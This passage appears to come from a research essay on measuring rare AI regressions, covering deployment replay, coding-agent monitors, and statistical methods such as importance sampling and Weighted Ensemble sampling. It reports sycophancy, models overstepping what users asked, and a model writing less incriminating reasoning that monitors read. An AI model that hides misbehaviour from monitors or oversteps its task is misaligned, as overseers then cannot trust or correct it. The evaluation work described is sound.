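Williams and colleagues reused graders that OpenAI had validated for its system cards, the safety reports that accompany its releases, but they don't report the graders' sensitivity or specificity. The match between forecasts and outcomes doesn't test the graders, because both come from the same graders. If a grader missed half of all harassment before and after the release, the forecast could still match the measured rate perfectly.

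OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 appeared to fabricate facts more often than GPT-5.4 in replayed conversations. OpenAI suspects that removing personal details from the conversations causes the grader to flag fabrication falsely, and that these false alarms may affect the two versions differently. If so, some of the apparent regression comes from the measurement.

The system card does give accuracy figures for a separate monitor that reviews coding agents. The monitor rates severity from 0 to 4. On 21 real transcripts that OpenAI had labelled as severity 3, it gave a rating of 3 or higher in 97.6% of repeated trials. On 63 borderline transcripts, the figure was 69%. OpenAI also tested how the monitor handles unfamiliar problems by removing the relevant category from its instructions. The monitor then rated fewer than half of the severity 3 cases at 3 or higher, though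 it rated 95% of them at 2 or higher. Human reviewers mainly read cases rated 3 or 4, so they could miss many new kinds of problems.

### Replaying coding agents

A coding agent reads files, runs commands and contacts other services, and a single task can involve hundreds of such steps. An unreleased model can't safely repeat them on live systems, where it could delete or leak data. OpenAI therefore had another model simulate the tools' responses.

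The test used about 120,000 trajectories (records of an agent's messages and actions) from OpenAI employees' work with GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 took over for the final turn of each one, and GPT-5.4 simulated the tools. The simulator had access to the original trajectory, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only versions of network services.

To check how realistic the simulation was, another copy of GPT-5.4 compared a real final turn with a simulated one and tried to identify the real one. It chose wrongly 11.6% of the time when the simulation ran without the extra resources. When the simulation had all of them, it chose wrongly 49.5% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own trajectories, its rates of misbehaviour were also close to the real ones.

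The original trajectory helps the simulator most when the new version issues the same commands as the old one. Williams and colleagues note that it helps less when the new version takes a substantially different path, which is where a regression is likely to be. The simulation could therefore look realistic in the realism test when averaged over all trajectories, even if it were poor on the ones that take a different path.

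The system card reports that GPT-5.5 was slightly more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in several categories, although nearly all of the misbehaviour was minor. The rate of severity 3 cases was 0.01% for both versions. OpenAI grouped the flagged trajectories and traced much of the difference to particular habits of GPT-5.5, such as treating existing work as its own or changing things when the user had only asked a question.

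OpenAI still uses the method. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. It also reports that Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, which OpenAI's monitors read. Some of the drop could therefore come from the monitors missing more misbehaviour, though Astra also behaved better in OpenAI's other tests.

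### Public conversations for outside auditors

Outside auditors rarely have access to a company's user conversations. Williams and colleagues tested a public substitute, WildChat, which contains conversations from 2023 and 2024 between ChatGPT and people who got free access in return for sharing them. They replayed 100,000 of these conversations through each of three GPT-5 models and compared the resulting rates with those in real traffic.

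Forecasts from WildChat conversations were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's own recent conversations. In 63.9% of comparisons, the WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would misbehave less. That is better than chance, but an auditor could not rely on it to decide whether a particular update had made a model's behavior worse.

Outsiders usually can't see a model's private reasoning. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for the misalignment categories from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, but the difference was not statistically significant.

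In a companion analysis, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested forecasts made from public chats for five OpenAI models. About 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. But errors were about 37 times larger for six behaviours that mostly involve tools or long tasks than for the others. WildChat contains few such tasks. About two-thirds of its conversations have no more than two user messages, and 3% consist of a single greeting.

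When replaying WildChat conversations, GPT-5.1 used its browser as a calculator about as often as it did in real use, although the models in the original conversations did not tend to do this. Old conversations can therefore reveal new faults, as long as users still send similar requests.

Sheahan and Carroll also replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts through 15 models from four companies. For the 11 models that also appeared in an assessment by Anthropic researchers, the two rankings agreed on 53 of 55 pairs. Using the same judge for every model allows such comparisons without private data, but the judge here was an OpenAI model, and Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that it may have been biased towards models from its own family.

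### How this differs from trigger analysis

Deployment Simulation estimates a failure rate for each version and compares the rates. Williams and colleagues grade every regenerated answer, rather than choosing which to grade based on differences between the two versions' answers. Their results therefore show how well replay works, but not whether a trigger check would make it more precise or reduce the grading.

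The test of GPT-5.5 on coding tasks came closer to the proposal because OpenAI ran both versions on the same prefixes. But its monitor still classified both versions' final turns on every prefix, and the system card compares overall rates instead of counting negative and positive flips.

Counting flips could make the existing data more informative. In replay, the rate of hateful content was 14.3 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2 and 25.1 for GPT-5.4, a rise of 10.8. If each rate came from a separate sample of 200,000 answers, the standard error of the difference would be about 4.4. If both versions instead answered the same 200,000 prefixes, and GPT-5.4 failed on two-thirds of those where GPT-5.2 failed, the standard error would be about 3.2, and the rise would go from 2.4 standard errors to 3.4. The gain depends on how many prefixes cause both versions to fail, a number OpenAI has not reported.

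A trigger check could also reduce the amount of grading, since applying 20 grading instructions to 200,000 answers takes 4 million judgements for each version. Hardly any of the answers are failures, so a fast, inexpensive grader could check all of them and pass a pair to the full grader if either answer looks suspicious. This would be more useful than checking for any difference between the two answers, which would flag almost every pair of long answers. The developer would still need to grade a random sample of the pairs that the fast grader didn't pass on.

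### What a replayed answer cannot show

Replay ends before the user responds, so it can miss failures that become visible only in the user's reply. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) used AI models to find ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood got worse. These were about twice as likely as others to contain violations of OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour. In one example, a user asked for an Excel macro to delete certain data, without making clear whether to delete cells or entire rows. ChatGPT wrote code that deleted rows, and the user ran it and reported losing all their data. A grader who saw only the code could easily have accepted it.

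Other failures build up over several answers. Sheahan describes a conversation in which ChatGPT ended eight consecutive messages with the same offer of further help, until the user told it to stop. Each message was harmless by itself. A replay of the eighth would include seven earlier answers from the old version, so it would not show whether the new version would have started repeating the offer on its own.

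In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating more than one turn did not meaningfully improve their forecasts. But their graders assess only the final answer, so this is weak evidence about failures that span a conversation. OpenAI runs separate tests for mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance, in which a simulated user responds to each answer. The simulated users are deliberately difficult, so these tests don't estimate how often failures occur in ordinary use.

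The forecast for emotional reliance was one of the poorer ones. Replay predicted a small fall with GPT-5.4, but the rate rose from 12.6 to 32.1 per 100,000. Dependence on a chatbot seems likely to develop over many exchanges, which could explain the error, though poor replay conditions could also explain it.

People may also use a new version differently. If it is better at long programming tasks, they will send it longer ones, which will be rare in last month's conversations. A live A/B test includes some of this change because its users can adapt to the version they get. It also records whether they rephrase a question, give up or come back the next day. But real people receive any bad answers, and a short test ends before habits have changed much.

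### Two failures that live measurements missed

OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o passed an A/B test that tracked thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. But the update had added thumbs ratings to its training rewards, so OpenAI was judging the model partly by a measure that training had just encouraged the model to improve.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company released it anyway because of the favourable results from users, and later called this the wrong decision. In its first public statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

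Replay could have helped detect the sycophancy, because flattery is visible in a single answer, but only if someone had been looking for it. None of OpenAI's tests before the release tracked sycophancy. An open-ended audit might have revealed the change without a grader designed to detect it.

The measured extent of Anthropic's 2025 routing error depended on whether the company counted requests or users. In the worst hour, the error affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. But about 30% of the people using Claude Code, the company's coding agent, had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Some had many, because the system tended to send a user's later messages to the same server as the first. Others noticed nothing, and users' reports seemed to contradict each other.

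Replay would probably have missed this fault, because it arose in the routing of live requests. A test that sent the same conversations to correctly configured servers would have found nothing wrong. In response, Anthropic planned to run its quality tests continuously on the live service. It also said that users' descriptions of specific problems helped isolate the faults. Its privacy rules had slowed the investigation by limiting which conversations engineers could read, and such rules also limit which conversations a company can replay.

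Claude Code had similar trouble in 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints to three changes, which each affected a different part of the traffic at a different time. Together they looked like a general decline, and the company's tests did not reproduce the problems at first. One change was meant to delete the model's earlier reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, it deleted the reasoning again on every later turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. A replay would reproduce this fault only if it included sessions with a long pause and ran them through the same faulty software, instead of giving the model its full history.

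## How rare can a regression be before random sampling misses it?

A random sample can reveal a regression only if it contains some of the inputs on which the two versions differ. If a share p of all inputs is triggered, the chance that n random inputs include none of them is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The chance that a random sample of n inputs includes no triggered inputs falls to 5% when n is about 3/p, where p is the fraction of inputs that are triggered. If 1 input in 1,000 is triggered, a developer needs to sample about 3,000 inputs for a 95% chance of drawing at least one triggered input.

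Estimating the trigger rate p takes more data. When triggers are rare, the standard error of the number found is about the square root of that number. If a sample contains 25 triggered inputs, the standard error of that count is about 5, so the estimated rate has a relative standard error of about 20%. Finding 25 triggered inputs takes a sample of about 25/p inputs.

The overall effect is harder still to measure, because many triggered inputs keep the same grade and some improve. In the earlier audit, 30% of triggered inputs were negative flips and 10% were positive flips. With that mix, the developer needs about 250/p inputs to get a standard error equal to 20% of the overall effect, even if every triggered pair is graded.

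| Trigger rate | Inputs for a 95% chance of at least one | Inputs to measure the trigger rate to 20% | Inputs to measure the overall effect to 20% | Triggered messages a day on ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 25,000 | 250,000 | 2.5 million |
| 1 in 200,000 | 600,000 | 5 million | 50 million | 12,500 |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 250 million | 2.5 billion | 250 |

The last column assumes 2.5 billion messages a day, a reported figure that Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) quote in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. At a trigger rate of 1 in 10 million, about 75 messages a day would go from passing to failing. To measure the overall effect to within 20%, OpenAI would have to run a whole day's messages through both versions.

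### What a few hundred thousand conversations can show

OpenAI expects Deployment Simulation to measure rates as low as 1 in 200,000 messages. That limit matches the size of OpenAI's samples, which contained about 200,000 conversations from each of the three earlier models. A behaviour at that rate would appear once in such a sample on average, but 37% of samples would not contain it at all, so detecting it reliably takes several times as many conversations.

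Someone also has to notice a regression once it has been sampled. When Williams and colleagues searched about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour, they assumed that their audit would find any kind that appeared at least ten times. They allowed for up to ten new kinds and wanted at most a 5% chance of missing any that occurred at or above a threshold frequency. Under these conditions, the threshold is 2.86 in 100,000, or about 1 in 35,000. Catching misbehaviour that occurs with frequency p therefore takes about 20/p conversations, so 200,000 conversations would give a threshold of 1 in 10,000.

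Even if there are no positive flips, a developer needs at least five negative flips to show that failures have increased, using the one-sided exact version of McNemar's test at the 5% significance level. For an 80% chance of finding at least five, the sample must be large enough to contain 6.7 on average. If 1 input in 200,000 is a negative flip, that requires about 1.3 million inputs.

### Rare inputs and rare answers

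A model with a failure rate of 1 in 200,000 may always fail on 1 input in 200,000 and never on the others, or it may have a 1 in 200,000 chance of failing on each input. If the developer generates one answer per input, both cases produce the same number of failures on average.

They differ when the developer generates several answers per input. Let q be the probability that the model fails on a given input. With n inputs and k answers to each, the variance of the estimated failure rate is

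(variance of q between inputs) / n + (average of q(1 − q)) / (nk)

If failures come from rare inputs that always fail, the second term is zero and extra answers to the same input don't help. If every input has the same small chance of producing a failure, the first term is zero and only the total number of answers matters. Suppose a developer generates 1,000 answers to each of 1,000 inputs. The chance of seeing at least one failure is 0.5% in the first case and 99.3% in the second. With one answer to each of a million inputs, the chance is 99.3% in both cases.

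Repeated answers to the same input are still useful when inputs are scarce or when a few requests matter a lot. They also help diagnose a failure. If the model fails on nearly all of 100 further attempts at the same input, the failure is caused by the input rather than by random variation between answers.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses separate measures for the two cases. Behaviour frequency is the share of inputs whose failure probability exceeds a chosen threshold, so it counts only inputs that fail fairly often. Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when each of many inputs gets one answer. It can be high even if no single input is likely to fail, because small probabilities add up.

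Trigger analysis helps only when a regression is confined to rare inputs. If an update slightly raises the failure probability on every input, the developer has no unaffected inputs to leave out. Pairing the two versions' results on each input doesn't help either, because their failures on the same input are then unrelated.

Models do give rare answers, at least to dangerous requests. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on 313 harmful requests, without trying to get around their safety training. When Llama 3.1 8B always chose the most probable token, it complied harmfully with 1.6% of the requests. When it gave 10,000 random answers to each request, at least one answer was harmful for 74.0% of them. Qwen2.5 7B also started at 1.6% but reached only 63.9%, so comparing single answers would have missed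 this difference between the models.

The grader may have inflated these figures. A grader that wrongly flags 1 harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for 63% of requests after 10,000 attempts at each, even if the model never failed.

### Sampling from an unsafe copy of the model

Several recent methods estimate rare failure rates with fewer samples than random sampling needs. Their experiments measure one model at a time, so whether they can also measure a difference between two versions depends on the method.

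Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, which draws from a distribution where failures are common and then corrects for the change. They make an unsafe copy of the model, called the proposal model, and let it write the answers. Each harmful answer then counts in proportion to

weight = (probability that the original model writes this answer) / (probability that the unsafe copy writes it)

Suppose the unsafe copy writes 1,000 answers and 500 are harmful. If the original model was 5,000 times less likely to write each harmful answer, the 500 count as 500/5,000, or 0.1 failures, so its estimated failure rate is 0.1 in 1,000, or 1 in 10,000. At that rate, a direct sample of 1,000 answers from the original model would contain no failures about 90% of the time.

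To make the unsafe copy, Angell and colleagues compare the model's average internal activations on harmful and harmless requests. The difference between the averages gives a direction associated with refusing, and partly removing it from the activations makes the model more likely to comply. The copy must also stay close to the original, or the weights will vary too much, so the researchers mix the two models' probabilities, or use the copy to generate only the first part of an answer and the original to generate the rest. They choose the settings using a tenth of the requests.

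Estimates from 1,000 of these answers generally agreed with estimates from 10,000 direct samples. Angell and colleagues report that the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples overall. But the comparison left out requests for which direct sampling found no failures, so it tests the method only down to failure rates of about 1 in 10,000. Some of the estimates are far lower, including one of 5 in a trillion, and checking them by direct sampling isn't feasible.

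The method estimates how often a model fails on a given request but doesn't search for requests on which the model fails. This is a serious limitation, because a small change of wording can greatly change how often the model fails. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Qwen2.5's estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from 0.02% to 45% with the worst paraphrase.

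To compare two versions on one request, a developer could calculate each answer's weight under each version and average the difference between the two weights over the harmful answers. The grader would judge each answer only once, so it could not treat the same answer differently depending on which version wrote it.

Long answers make this difficult, because the weight of an answer is a product of one ratio per token. If the logarithm of each ratio varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1, 1,000 answers of 100 tokens each carry about as much information as 370 equally weighted ones. At 500 tokens each, they carry about as much as 7, and at 2,000 tokens the weights are useless. Letting the original model finish each answer avoids much of the problem, since the probabilities of the later tokens are then equal and cancel. But they can't cancel for two different versions at once,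 so the developer would probably need a separate unsafe copy of each version and would subtract one estimate from the other. This also requires access to both versions' parameters.

### Copying the promising partial answers

Weighted Ensemble sampling, which Liu and colleagues adapted from physics simulations, samples from the original model, so it does not need an unsafe copy. The model writes many answers at once, pausing at intervals. At each pause, the method groups the partial answers by how likely they seem to end in failure, duplicates answers in sparse groups and discards some from crowded ones. It then adjusts the answers' weights to keep each group's total weight the same.

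For example, suppose that 2 of 100 partial answers look as if they may turn toxic. Each answer starts with a weight of 0.01. The method might generate 50 continuations from the harmless group, each with a weight of 0.0196, and 50 from the suspicious group, each with a weight of 0.0004. If 5 of the suspicious continuations and none of the others end up toxic, the estimated probability is 5 × 0.0004, or 0.2%. A poor grouping makes the estimate noisier, but it is still right on average.

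Liu and colleagues tested the method by estimating how often a small model that writes children's stories would continue a given opening with toxic text. About a million direct samples gave an estimate of 1.24 in 100,000. The best version of the new method gave an average estimate of 1.29 in 100,000 over 40 runs of 14,336 answers each.

The average across runs closely matched the reference figure, but single runs were very unreliable. Their standard deviation was 2.00 in 100,000, larger than the probability being estimated. Direct sampling with the same number of answers would have a standard deviation of about 2.9 in 100,000, so the method improved precision only as much as doubling the sample would. The close match is also partly luck, because the reference figure is based on just 13 toxic stories.

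In the same test, estimates from Angell and colleagues' method had a standard deviation of 3.72 in 100,000, higher than with direct sampling. The best grouping used the model's internal activations at first and a toxicity score later. Using the score throughout was also worse than direct sampling.

For harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B, Weighted Ensemble sampling's estimates of failure probabilities differed from the reference values by 14% to 26%, compared with 31% to 129% for Angell and colleagues' method. The failures had probabilities between 0.25% and 3.8%, so they were not very rare, and each result is an average of only five runs.

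A developer comparing two versions would need a separate run for each, and the variances of the two estimates would add. In the story test, the estimated difference between versions would have a standard error of about 2.8 in 100,000, so the developer could not detect even a doubling of the failure rate from one run of each version.

### Searching for rare inputs

For rare inputs, a developer has to search among inputs rather than answers. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) introduces RARETRAP, a method that does this without access to the model's internals. It turns 200 random numbers into a 40-token prompt, using a fixed formula based on how a small "surrogate" model represents tokens. This defines a precise population of prompts, so a failure rate over it has a clear meaning.

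RARETRAP then approaches the rare failure in steps. One experiment estimated how often prompts from this population make Claude Sonnet 4.6 produce at least 6,000 tokens at medium reasoning effort.

1. The method sent 1,000 random prompts. A tenth of the answers had at least 492 tokens.
2. It kept the prompts behind those answers and made small changes to their random numbers, rejecting any change that brought the answer below 492 tokens. This produced a new set of 1,000, a tenth of which reached 1,022 tokens.
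3. It repeated the process from 1,022 tokens, and a tenth of the next set reached 2,243.
4. In the final set, about 23% reached 6,000.

The estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.233, or about 1 in 4,300. The search took 3,700 calls to the model, and the same number of random prompts would have produced fewer than one such answer on average. For GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning effort, the estimated chance of reaching 20,000 tokens was 1.3%.

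These figures are a poor guide to ordinary use because the prompts are strings of tokens that people would hardly ever type. The provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts to Claude. Changing the surrogate model can also change an estimate by up to two orders of magnitude. For one Nemotron model, the chance of a 20,000-token answer was 54.5% with one surrogate and 0.9% with another. Eshra and colleagues describe the estimates as controlled reference measures, not as rates in deployment. In all four cases where they compared RARETRAP with direct sampling, its average over five runs fell within direct sampling's 95% confidence interval. They don't claim that it is accurate for much rarer events.

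RARETRAP extends to two versions more naturally than the other methods do because, with a fixed surrogate, both versions face the same population of prompts. A developer could also search directly for triggered inputs by looking for prompts on which the new version's answer is much longer than the old version's. Eshra and colleagues scored one model at a time, so this remains untested. The search needs a failure that varies by degree, such as excessive length, so that it can move gradually towards worse cases, which it couldn't do with a wrong date.

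Searches among inputs can also fail without warning. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, study how often a random input makes a small model choose a particular token, at probabilities from 1 in 100,000 down to 1 in a billion. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling over inputs often finds no input that makes the model choose the token, and returns an estimate of zero. Parulekar and Liu instead search the model's internal activations, in steps like those of RARETRAP. This produces fewer zero estimates, but it relies on an assumed distribution of activations, and the activations it finds may not correspond to any real input.

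### Extrapolating from the worst inputs

Jones and colleagues try to predict failures that are too rare to appear in the test. They measure the failure probability on each test input, then use the highest of these to predict the highest failure probability in a much larger set of inputs.

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, suggests how these probabilities should grow. If P is the failure probability that only 1 input in n exceeds, the method assumes that −log P is proportional to a power of n. Suppose the failure probability is 10⁻⁶ for the worst input in 100 and 10⁻⁴ for the worst in 1,000. Then −log₁₀ P has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4, and each further tenfold increase in n should cut it by a third again. The worst input in 10,000 should therefore fail about 0.2% of the time, and the worst in 100,000 about 1.7%. The researchers fit this relationship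 to the ten highest probabilities in the test.

They tried this on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their two base versions, using another model to write requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They used 100 to 1,000 test requests to forecast the worst case among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the test requests, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

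The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average and the 72% figure cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were wrong by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues warn that a forecast based on ten values depends heavily on which inputs are in the test.

Angell and colleagues later criticised how the study measured failure. Because repeated sampling takes so much computing, most of its experiments used the probability of one fixed harmful text, even though a model can give a harmful answer in many other wordings. Angell and colleagues used their own estimates instead and found that 30% of their paraphrased requests predicted the worst cases in the other 70% well. But they split the paraphrases at random, so most requests in the 70% were rewordings of requests in the 30%, which makes prediction much easier than it would be for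 new topics.

Other researchers have built on the approach but have not settled how accurate it is. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) applies it outside language-model behaviour and fine-tunes the model under test to make forecasts of its worst failures more accurate.

Extrapolation is poorly suited to comparing versions. The worst input for the old version may be harmless for the new one, so the difference between two forecast maximums does not measure the change on any particular input or the average change. And if each forecast can easily be wrong by a factor of ten, comparing them will not reveal a doubling of the risk.

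### Reweighting a targeted sample

A developer can also keep to real traffic but take more inputs from the areas where failures seem likely. To estimate the rate in normal traffic, each input needs the weight

weight = (share of traffic from its group) / (share of the sample from its group)

Suppose the old version failed mainly on questions about tax law, which make up 0.1% of traffic. The developer draws 50,000 tax questions and 50,000 other requests, so each tax question has a weight of 0.002 and each of the other requests has a weight of about 2. If the new version regresses on 1 tax question in 1,000, the sample will contain about 50 negative flips. Their weights add up to 0.1, and dividing by the sample size of 100,000 gives the correct overall rate of 1 in a million, with a standard error of about 14%. An ordinary random sample would need 50 million inputs for the same precision.

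Now suppose that the regression affects 1 in a million of the other requests and no tax questions. About 95% of such samples would contain no negative flips and give an estimate of zero. Most of the rest would contain a single flip with a weight of 2 and give an estimate of 1 in 50,000, which is 20 times too high. As with the earlier sample of unflagged inputs, the estimate is right on average but varies too much between samples to be useful.

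The effective sample size, a common check on the weights, would not reveal the problem. It is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Here it is about 50,000, which looks adequate because the calculation uses the weights of all the inputs, not just the failures. If the sample contains failures, a more useful check is how much of the estimate comes from the few failures with the largest weights. If it contains no failures outside the targeted group, the 3/p rule applies to the rest of the traffic, so 50,000 requests without a flip rule out only rates above about 1 in 17,000.

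Including some ordinary traffic in the sample limits how large the weights can get. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) combines samples from several distributions by weighting each item according to its probability under the whole mixture. If a tenth of such a mixture is ordinary traffic, no weight can exceed 10. If the developer samples only tax questions, weighting cannot account for failures on other inputs, because those inputs can never be selected.

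A targeted sample can miss a new kind of failure. Liu and colleagues showed this by changing the definition of failure rather than the model. They set up several methods to find highly toxic stories, then lowered the threshold so that milder ones also counted, which raised the true rate from 4.4 to 28.9 in 100,000. When they reused the original samples, Angell and colleagues' method estimated a rate of 12.1, missing more than half of the failures. Weighted Ensemble sampling, which draws from the original model, was wrong by 1% to 14%, depending on how it grouped partial answers.

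A new version can fail on inputs where the old one never did, and a sample built from the old version's failures will contain few of those inputs. To reach rarer failures, Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for the oversampling. They warn that this would still miss failures that arise from a new model's abilities if old conversations do not use those abilities. Random sampling also gives no assurance against a trigger that an adversary has hidden, because the adversary can choose one that ordinary users never send.
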